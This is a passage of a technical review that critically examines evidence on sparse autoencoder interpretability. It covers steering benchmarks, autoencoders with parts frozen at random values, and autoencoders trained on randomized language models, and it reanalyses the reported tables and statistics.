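A direction computed from labelled examples is a much stronger substitute than a random one. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares SAE latents with such directions and with simply asking for the concept in the prompt. The task is to work a given concept into the answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept is present (C), whether the answer follows the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean,

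score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

taken as zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, while a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero, as does gibberish full of it. Unlike the RAVEL average, this metric gives almost nothing to a method that leaves the model alone.

In *AxBench*, prompting steered best, and difference-of-means directions also beat the SAE latents. *AxBench* acknowledges that SAEs find many steering directions without labels. As with DAS, the better results from labelled directions therefore do not show whether another unlabelled method would have done as well as the SAE.

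*AxBench* also mentions a more favourable result from 2024. Karvonen and others used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in its code, and reported better results than the baselines. The brief account in *AxBench* doesn't mention any substitute for the latents. Without one, the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that interpretable features were necessary. A suitable substitute would be the average difference between activations on code with and without regular expressions, removed at the same tokens as the latents.

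Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, come closer to a replacement ablation because they used labelled examples for both the raw-activation and the SAE directions. Their three tasks were resolving conflicts between knowledge sources, changing sentiment and reducing toxic language. The raw-activation direction was the difference of means between positive and negative examples. For one SAE version, they ranked latents by the same kind of difference and summed the decoder directions of the top ones, weighted by activity. The table gives success rates in percent and the share of the latents' gain that the raw-activation direction retained.

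| Model and task | No steering | Raw difference of means | Probe direction | Latents selected by difference of means | Retained share of raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B: knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-7B: sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B: toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B: knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 | 1.11 |
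| Gemma-2-2B: sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B: toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 0.73 |

The chosen latents outperformed the raw difference of means in five of the six rows. Liu and colleagues also tried three other rules for selecting latents, and all three did better than the difference of means in the same five rows and worse in the fourth. This is some of the better evidence that an SAE can supply useful directions for steering, and labels can't explain the result.

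The two directions are closely related, which helps to explain what the SAE might be adding. Suppose the experimenter kept every latent and weighted each by the difference in its mean activity. The sum would be

Σⱼ (mean zⱼ on positives − mean zⱼ on negatives) dⱼ = mean x̂ on positives − mean x̂ on negatives,

which is the raw difference of means apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. Keeping only the top latents drops most of the terms. Liu and colleagues weight the remaining latents slightly differently, but the SAE still acts roughly as a filter on the labelled direction, and it may help by removing incidental differences between the examples. That requires latents that separate useful from useless parts of the difference. It doesn't require anyone to understand them, and with a hundred or more latents in the sum, nobody is likely to read them all.

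Some of the lead may also come from stronger edits. On the Llama sentiment task, where the latents had their largest absolute lead over the raw difference, their fluency score was 3.98, compared with 4.37 for the raw difference and 4.43 without steering. The raw difference might have had a larger effect if it had been applied at a strength that reduced fluency as much.

Liu and colleagues also replaced some of the latents at random. They kept the top 50, drew another 50 from the next 100 in the ranking, and repeated the draw 32 times. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. A few of the 32 would probably do so by luck even if the ranking were sound, but the result suggests that the exact choice of lower-ranked latents isn't crucial. They attribute the result to the SAE splitting a concept into several similar latents, some of which rank low despite being useful for steering.

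### Can better selection close the gap?

Several replies to *AxBench* argue that it used the wrong latents. Because a latent's description may not predict its effect on the output, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, gives each latent an output score. The score measures how well the latent's effect on the model's next word matches the words that its decoder direction appears to promote. Removing latents with low output scores increased the average success of steering, even in later layers. As a control, the paper removed the same number of latents at random.

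*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared this method with a selector of its own. It measures the model's confidence by

C = −(1/k) Σ log p, summed over the k most likely next tokens,

and keeps the latents that change C most when amplified, in either direction. Neither the formula nor the selection uses descriptions. The table gives average steering scores on the *AxBench* scale of 0 to 2.

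| Latents included | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tested latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These are large relative gains from a low base. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% for its selector over the output score, but the averages in the table imply only about 30%. The difference might arise because the paper averaged the percentage gains of individual SAEs. The paper also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which could inflate the result unless the final scores came from fresh tests.

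A bigger problem is that dropping a latent also drops the concept it was supposed to produce. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of ten concepts, and five score 0.3 while the other five score zero, for an average of 0.15. Removing the five failures doubles the average to 0.3, but no latent steers any better than before, and the SAE still can't produce the five missing concepts. The random-removal control shows that the output score identifies latents that steer well, but it doesn't account for the lost concepts. A fair comparison with labelled directions would either keep the full list of concepts or remove the failures from both sets.

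Many chosen latents can fail to steer a model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) started with 300 latents that were more active on prompts for a task than on neutral ones, and discarded those that barely changed the model's output. It then looked for the lowest strength at which each latent steered the model successfully. At layer 20 of a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the latents failed at every strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. A poor result for SAEs at one layer may therefore be due more to the layer than to the dictionary.

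Jørgensen and Hansen's SAE steering came close to the fine-tuning baseline in *AxBench*. They avoided losing concepts by relabelling latents instead of only filtering them, replacing the public labels from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. They also saw signs that both very sparse and less sparse SAEs could work. Their result counters the claim that SAEs can't steer well, because the dictionary contained the right latents but the public labels had failed to identify them. Testing whether the dictionary itself was responsible for the result would require running the same supervised procedure on neurons or principal components.

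### Interpretability scores and steering scores

If interpretability helps with steering, we might expect SAEs with more interpretable latents to steer better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this with 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. It checked, for every pair of SAEs, whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs where the two scores agree on which SAE is better minus the share where they disagree, was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

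Sparsity may explain part of this association, because it can affect both scores. Among SAEs with about the same L0, tau averaged 0.165, and its interval included zero. Tau was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It was −0.22 for an L0 of about 520, but each level had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be chance.

The paper then reports that the relation disappears once one selects the latents that steer best, citing the correlation of −0.07 mentioned near the start. But that correlation is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score afterwards. If selection raises one SAE from 0.20 to 0.35 and another from 0.10 to 0.25, the first gains 75% and the second 150%, yet the first still steers better. The same absolute gain is a larger percentage for an SAE that starts low, so interpretability could still correlate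 positively with the final score even if its correlation with the percentage gain is zero or negative.

Both correlations also compare whole SAEs, averaging over many latents in each, so they can't show whether a latent with an accurate description steers better than a poorly described one in the same SAE. Testing that would require steering at matched strength with latents that have similar effects on the model's output but different interpretability scores.

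## Autoencoders whose parts are frozen at random values

A frozen SAE keeps the dictionary's size, its sparsity and much of its training, but one part of it stays at or near random values. Neurons, principal components and labelled directions instead replace the whole SAE with a different tool. If a frozen SAE does as well as a fully trained one, the task didn't depend on what the frozen part would have learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, posted in February 2026 and later revised) makes this comparison on four common measures of SAE quality: reconstruction, description scores, sparse probing, and editing facts in RAVEL.

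### What each version can still learn

Korznikov and colleagues built three versions, each of which restricts either the encoder vectors eⱼ or the decoder directions dⱼ.

In the frozen decoder, every dⱼ keeps its random starting value. The encoder trains as usual, so the SAE can still learn which texts should activate each random direction.

In the frozen encoder, every eⱼ keeps its random starting value, and the SAE learns only the decoder and the activation thresholds. Each latent's score for a text is therefore the text's dot product with a random vector. Training sets how high that score must be to activate the latent, and what the latent then adds to the reconstruction.

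The soft-frozen decoder variant trains the encoder fully and lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting value stays at or above 0.8.

All of these SAEs are partly trained. Even the one with a frozen encoder learns a decoder with about 170 million parameters on the smaller of the two models.

The team tried isotropic random values and random values matched to the covariance of real activations. The main results use covariance-matched values for the frozen decoder and isotropic values for the other two versions, because those worked better in each case.

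### Similar scores on three tasks

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with further tests on layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The trained and frozen versions used the same data in the same order and the same training settings.

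Most of the comparisons used two recent autoencoder designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

To score latent descriptions, the team sampled 200 latents from each SAE, leaving out those that were almost never active. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 passages, and a second copy of the model judged which of 100 other passages would activate it. Half of those 100 passages did activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5.

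Korznikov and colleagues say that the frozen versions "match fully-trained SAEs". For BatchTopK, they report scores of 0.87 for the frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE on descriptions, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing.

These numbers come from more than one frozen SAE. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with an L0 of 160.

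| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single version matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which is far behind on editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is well behind on probing.

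The soft-frozen decoder also scored well on descriptions, with a mean of 0.88. Its latents included one for words expressing kindness and one for phrases about future events and deadlines. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, though one of the best was for the names of sports teams.

### A test with known features

The true features of Gemma and Llama are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

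When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each recovered 3 of them, although they explained 67% of the variance. In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred. JumpReLU recovered 225 features and BatchTopK recovered 297, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Both explained 71% of the variance.

The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recover only 9% of true features. The revised abstract limits this claim to three of four designs, which recovered 7–9%. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each token, recovered 43%. The test therefore shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its directions are wrong, but not that SAEs in general must.

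Recovery also looks worse when every feature counts equally than when common features count for more. Based on the range of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Whether the rarer features matter depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for signs of deception, for example, may care most about a feature that is hardly ever active.

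The artificial space also has 20 features active in only 100 dimensions, so each one interferes with the measurement of the others. In the version with equal frequencies, an encoder could have the true directions and activate the 20 latents with the largest dot products, and by a rough calculation only about a third of its choices would be correct. The same calculation gives about two thirds for Gemma, assuming that 160 of 73,728 features are active in its 2,304 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features are really active in Gemma at once, but the artificial task may well be harder.

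Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial features are independent, unlike a real network's, but doubt that adding realistic correlations would help. They reran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated, hierarchical features. TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 between true features and their closest latents, depending on the number of latents allowed. The other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. Chanin got better results on the same kind of data, where five SAE designs averaged 0.56 to 0.79, but Chanin's measure pairs latents and features one to one, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

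TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. Alternatively, the real-data metrics might be unable to detect even a large difference in how many features an SAE recovers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a real model whose features are already known.

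### How much of the probing score remained

The next table shows single-latent probing scores for all six combinations of model, layer and design. For the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, it gives the better score from the two kinds of random values. The last column compares the best frozen version with the trained SAE, using 0.5, the score for guessing, as the score with no tool.

| Model and layer | Design | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Best retained share |
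|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.672 | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.736 | 0.727 | 0.701 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.95 |
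| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.685 | 0.682 | 0.90 |

The best frozen version kept between 75% and 99% of the gain over guessing. Choosing the best of five candidates inflates these figures slightly. The abstract's scores, 0.69 against 0.72, come from the first row. The gap was larger at layer 19, where the trained SAEs did best.

The revised version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes significance tests. They compare the trained SAE with five frozen versions across two designs and three layers, giving 30 comparisons for each metric. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for single-latent probing and 20 for editing. It was not significantly better in 19 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons, which is about a third, though the paper describes this share as roughly a quarter.

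The probing results depended heavily on which part stayed random. The trained SAE was significantly better than the frozen encoder in 11 of 12 comparisons, the frozen decoder in 8 of 12, and the soft-frozen decoder in 2 of 6.

Each version had only three training runs, so these tests can easily miss a real difference. At layer 12, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.008 higher on editing than the trained one. The 90% confidence interval for this difference is about −0.07 to 0.09, based on the reported spread between runs. The trained SAE scored only about 0.22 higher than an edit that does nothing, so these results are consistent with the soft-frozen version losing nearly a third of that advantage.

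Small gaps in probing are also hard to measure. Chanin estimates that a gap below 0.035 between two single runs of this test isn't reliable. The gap in the abstract is 0.029, although it is an average over three runs.

One objection to the single-latent test is that an SAE might represent a concept with a group of latents. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer with individual latents, so a dictionary that worked only in groups would undermine those uses. They also point to the results with five latents, where the best frozen version scored 3.0% to 7.9% below the trained one. But guessing would already score 0.5, and if we count only the accuracy above that, the best frozen versions lost between 7% and 18%. For BatchTopK at layer 19, accuracy was 0.900 with the trained SAE and 0.829 with the best frozen version, so the probe made about 70% more mistakes with the frozen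 one.

### Two of the metrics ignore the decoder

Probing and description scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Chanin showed this with one of Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by shuffling its decoder, so that each latent contributed some other latent's direction. As a further control, Chanin replaced all the SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to give the same L0. The table shows scores for descriptions, editing and probing with five latents.

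| SAE | Probing | Descriptions | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's trained SAE | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Same SAE with the decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random SAE with the same L0 | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined editing but had no measurable effect on the other two scores. This changes how to interpret the frozen SAEs, because the frozen and soft-frozen decoders both come with fully trained encoders. Their probing and description scores show that an encoder can learn useful patterns of activity while working with a poor decoder, but they don't directly measure the restricted decoder itself.

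Testing whether those two metrics reward learning requires freezing the encoder. The frozen-encoder version kept 61% to 80% of the gain in single-latent probing, and its latents were much harder to describe. By this test, learning improves both scores.

But much of each score doesn't require learning. Chanin's random SAE achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's gain over guessing on both metrics. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the strong probing results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. Repeating the test with dictionaries of different sizes would check this explanation. If it is right, the frozen encoder's share of the gain should be smaller with smaller dictionaries.

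Guessing, which scores 0.5, is therefore a lenient baseline for comparing SAEs. At layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.849 on five-latent probing, the frozen decoder 0.797 and the frozen encoder 0.731. If we treat the frozen encoder's score as that of a BatchTopK encoder that hasn't learned any directions, the frozen decoder kept 56% of the improvement from learning. With 0.5 as the baseline, it kept 85%.

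Trained SAEs of different quality can also get similarly good scores. On Chanin's synthetic data, probes with 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs varied widely in how well their directions matched the true ones. Scores on real text are further below the maximum, but if many mediocre SAEs can do well on a metric, it can't be used to tell which of them has the right features.

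The description scores raise a separate problem with using frozen SAEs as a replacement ablation. The soft-frozen latents were almost as easy to describe as the trained ones, so their success at editing can't show that editing works without interpretable features. The frozen encoder had the least describable latents and also did worst at single-latent probing in most rows of the table. That fits the idea that interpretability helps, but it would also happen if description and probing scores both rose with how much the encoder had learned.

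### Editing scores close to the floor

A JumpReLU SAE trained on Llama with a frozen, covariance-matched decoder failed at both reconstruction and probing. It explained 0.000 of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

An edit that does nothing scores slightly under 0.5 on RAVEL, so the collapsed SAE's score of 0.485 shows no success. That score is 92% of the trained SAE's 0.527, but this ratio is misleading because doing nothing would earn nearly the same percentage.

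If gains are measured from a floor of 0.485, the soft-frozen decoder on Llama retains 71% of the trained SAE's gain for BatchTopK and 86% for JumpReLU. The best frozen encoder retains 15% and 31%, respectively, and the best frozen decoder retains 13% and none. These shares are very uncertain because the trained SAEs' gains were below 0.05.

Layer 19 of Gemma is even less informative, because all the scores there, including those of the trained SAEs, lie between 0.491 and 0.512. The trained SAEs barely improved on doing nothing, so the frozen ones couldn't fall far behind them. The trained SAE's lead was still statistically significant in four of the ten comparisons, because the scores of most frozen versions hardly varied between runs.

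Only layer 12 has a substantial gain from which to compute a retained share. For BatchTopK, with 0.5 as the floor, the retained share was 1.04 for the soft-frozen decoder, 0.64 for the frozen encoder and 0.25 for the frozen decoder. The frozen-decoder result agrees with the name-completion experiment by Makelov and colleagues, in which an SAE with random decoder directions also did significantly worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder was not significantly worse than the trained SAE at editing in any model or layer. The claim that frozen SAEs match trained ones at editing therefore depends on how much the soft-frozen decoder is allowed to learn.

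### What a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen decoder after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. They suggest that this is lazy training, in which tiny adjustments to random directions produce most of the improvement. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that reconstruction can level off while dictionaries from different runs remain as dissimilar as random ones, which fits this account of early training.

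To argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't learn real features, they calculate the chance that a given feature direction lies within reach of any latent. For m latents in D dimensions and a minimum cosine similarity τ, that chance is at most

m · exp(−Dτ²/2) = 73,728 · exp(−2304 × 0.8²/2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶.

The conclusion holds for exact alignment, since no latent will be able to point precisely at an arbitrary feature. Partial alignment is much easier, as some simple geometry shows. Let r be a latent's random starting direction. The constraint allows any direction of the form

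d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is a unit vector at right angles to r. In 2,304 dimensions, r is almost at right angles to any chosen feature y, so training can make u nearly equal to y. The cosine similarity between d and y is then about 0.6, six times the 0.10 that the best of 73,728 untrained directions would reach.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a turn of 37 degrees, so the permitted adjustments aren't tiny. Combining several latents can also give a closer match to y. If ten latents all turn as far towards y as they can, and their random parts are at right angles to one another, the sum of their directions has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with y, because the learned parts add up while the random parts largely don't. The ten best untrained directions would reach only about 0.25. RAVEL's learned mask can take advantage of this because it can swap many latents at once.

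In the revision, the team tested stricter limits on BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12. The table adds the frozen decoder with isotropic values, which is the strictest case, and the geometric limit for each setting.

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with a chosen direction | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
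| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0.10, for the best latent | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that probing and editing stay largely stable from 0.80 to 0.95 while reconstruction gets worse. They take this as further evidence that the two metrics can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But even at 0.95, a latent can get three times closer to a chosen direction than the best random latent. With 0.5 as the floor, the retained share for editing falls from 1.04 to 0.82 over this range.

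The largest change comes from relaxing the limit from 1 to 0.95. This raises the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681, about three quarters of the way to the fully trained score, and closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance. Letting the decoder directions turn slightly therefore improves both measures substantially, so the soft-frozen decoder's success is poor evidence that learned directions don't matter. Probing scores show no such improvement, which makes sense because probing doesn't use the decoder.

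Examining the decoder directions would help show how much the soft-frozen decoder learns. The trained and soft-frozen SAEs start from identical values, so one could take the latents that RAVEL's mask selects in each and compare the total change they make to the activation. If the two changes point in the same direction, the soft-frozen SAE has learned the same edit in a different form. If they don't, two unrelated edits work equally well, which would be much stronger evidence against the trained features.

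### The proposed protocol and the responses

Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a new SAE design learns meaningful features to follow four steps:

1. Train the three frozen versions alongside the new SAE, on the same data and with the same settings.
2. Evaluate all four on the metrics used to support the claim.
3. Repeat with several random seeds where possible.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one overall pass or fail.

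Each of their own SAEs took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so the three extra ones would add about 36 hours per seed. The fourth step is especially useful because the frozen versions fail on different metrics. But the protocol doesn't include a score from a fully random SAE or from an edit that does nothing, and without those it is hard to judge whether a gap is small. It also recommends covariance-matched values for the frozen decoder, but that setting collapsed on Llama, so a designer who followed the recommendation there would have beaten the baseline easily.

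The conclusions of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* became more cautious in revision. The original abstract suggested that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, and a summary of the paper on the website Hugging Face called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". The revised abstract, for the machine-learning conference ICML, says instead that current metrics can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The paper describes the work as a contribution to evaluation standards and "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence supports this narrower claim much better, since the results are compatible with SAEs learning real features that don't raise their scores on these metrics.

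Heap et al. trained SAEs on networks with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and likewise call for routine randomized baselines. The frozen-SAE paper also includes a brief check on the image model CLIP, comparing the pictures that activate latents in trained and fully random SAEs. Trained latents sometimes showed clearer concepts in two of the four layers, but many trained latents in the other two were ambiguous.

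Chanin's audit comes closest to a replication. It cites the frozen-SAE results and uses several of the same metrics, but its random SAE scored clearly below the trained one on all six benchmarks. The two findings are compatible because only a single threshold in that random SAE was trained. Together they suggest that these metrics can detect a complete absence of learning but often fail to distinguish partial from full training. Chanin also warns that the random SAE's probing score was high enough for a casual user to mistake the SAE for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

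A random dictionary did much worse than a trained SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which matches corresponding items between, for instance, knowledge graphs or libraries of formal mathematics. The method compares items by their active latents and gives more weight to rare ones. Rare latents might help regardless of what they mean, so the paper replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents (131,072), sparsity and weighting.

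Before running this control, the experimenters decided to keep their claim about SAEs if the trained latents were significantly ahead in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random dictionary came within noise of the trained one in at least 8, they would attribute the result to the weighting of sparse codes instead. The random dictionary scored below even the model's plain activations in every comparison, so sparsity and weighting alone can't explain the result. Matching may need many informative latents at once, whereas a single-latent probe needs only one among thousands that happens to be informative. A frozen decoder with a trained encoder would be harder to beat on this task.

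## Autoencoders trained on randomized networks

A frozen SAE can learn only part of its dictionary, but it is applied to a trained network. A different control trains an SAE normally, using activations from a network with random weights as it processes ordinary text. If a method works as well with this SAE's latents as with those of an SAE trained on the trained network, the method's success isn't evidence about what the trained network learned.

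The test comes from research on image classifiers, where saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights and drew the maps again. If a map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the classifier learned, however convincing it looks. It may just reproduce the outlines of objects in the picture. Heap et al. applied the same check to SAEs.

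### Five versions of each network

Heap et al. used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four variants.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Starting values, before any training | Starting values, before any training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
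| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

The re-randomized versions match the scale of the trained weights, and this scale affects how activations grow from layer to layer. On several measures, they resembled the trained model more closely than the Step 0 version did. An experimenter who compares a trained network only with its starting weights may therefore attribute differences to learning when they come from the scale of the weights.

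For every version, Heap et al. trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and 64 latents per activation dimension on 100 million tokens of web text. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe and score them.

Their main score was fuzzing, which tests whether the scorer can use a latent's description to recognise the tokens that activate the latent. They report it as an AUROC, so random guessing scores 0.5.

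### Scores that hardly changed

On Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scoring gave similar results, as did a smaller set of SAEs trained on a billion tokens. The randomized versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction. Lan, Torr and colleagues found much the same on Pythia-70M in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Their SAEs explained on average 75% of the variance in the trained model and 71% in a version with random weights and learned embeddings.

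The noise control gives a token a new vector each time it occurs, so the activations for one occurrence of a word are unrelated to those for the next, and no description in terms of words could predict them. The control's low score therefore shows that fuzzing can detect latents unrelated to the text, but not that it can detect whether the network has learned anything.

Randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomized versions narrowed as the models grew. Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap et al. speculate that this happens because larger models had larger SAEs, whose latents can be more specific and so easier to recognise. One of their own checks counts against this explanation. When they shrank the SAE on Pythia-1B from 64 latents per dimension to 2, and k from 32 to 4, reconstruction became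 clearly worse but the description scores stayed about the same.

### Latents for single words

The latents from randomized networks look different from the trained model's when one reads the texts that activate them. In layer 12 of the Step 0 version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent was most active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. It responded to the word regardless of meaning, but its automatic description begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". Another latent, in a re-randomized version, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its description was about people or entities with authority.

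An SAE can easily learn latents like these from an untrained network, because each token's vector stays in the residual stream and still identifies the token. A latent that responds to a single token is easy to recognise in a fuzzing test, even from a description that gets the meaning wrong.

Heap et al. measured this by asking how a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. Take the passages that activate the latent most, and let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The token entropy is

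H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero, while one whose activity is split equally among "growth", "progress", "development" and "improvement" has an entropy of 2 bits.

In the trained models, average token entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise. Token entropy therefore distinguishes trained from randomized networks in later layers, where the description scores don't.

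High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy, with latents active on many unrelated tokens. Heap et al. therefore plotted entropy against fuzzing scores for individual latents in Pythia-6.9B. In the randomized versions, latents active on a wider range of tokens were harder to describe. The trained model also had latents that were active on a wide range of tokens but easy to describe, and these are the best candidates for something learned.

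Entropy is still a crude measure of abstraction, and Heap et al. call the analysis preliminary. A latent active on "trainer", "Trainer" and "trainers" gets a higher entropy than one active on "bank" only when it means the side of a river, although identifying that meaning takes far more understanding of the context.

Reproducibility may be another way to tell trained networks from randomized ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs from different random starts on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialized copy. The copy's latents could get high detection scores, but they didn't reappear from one SAE to the next. This is a little surprising, since a latent for a single word should be easy to find twice. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the main experiments used 16,384 latents, so each SAE may have learned latents for a different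 set of words.

### Where the structure comes from

Heap et al. consider two explanations for why SAEs do so well on random networks. The first is that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to recover, since most words are absent from most sentences, and random networks preserve that structure. The second is that random networks amplify this structure or even create it.

Preservation is easy to see for a single layer of weights. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of feature values, mostly near zero, the columns of D are the features' directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

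Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

Wx contains the same sparse values z, now along the new directions WD. An SAE trained on Wx can search for those directions just as it would have searched for the originals.

To test amplification, Heap et al. made artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features active at a time. They passed this data, and Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread, through a small random network with one hidden layer. SAEs trained on the original inputs could represent the feature data far more sparsely than the noise at the same accuracy. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which were fairly sparse for both inputs. Pre-trained word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

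Heap et al. don't decide between the explanations. The toy network lacks a residual stream, an important part of a language model, so its input can't pass through unchanged as a token's vector largely can in a transformer. One result from the full-size models fits amplification poorly. If layers made any input sparser, the noise control should have become easier to reconstruct in later layers, but its reconstruction errors tended to grow. However, that control used trained weights, and errors also grow when activations get larger, so this is only weak evidence for preservation.

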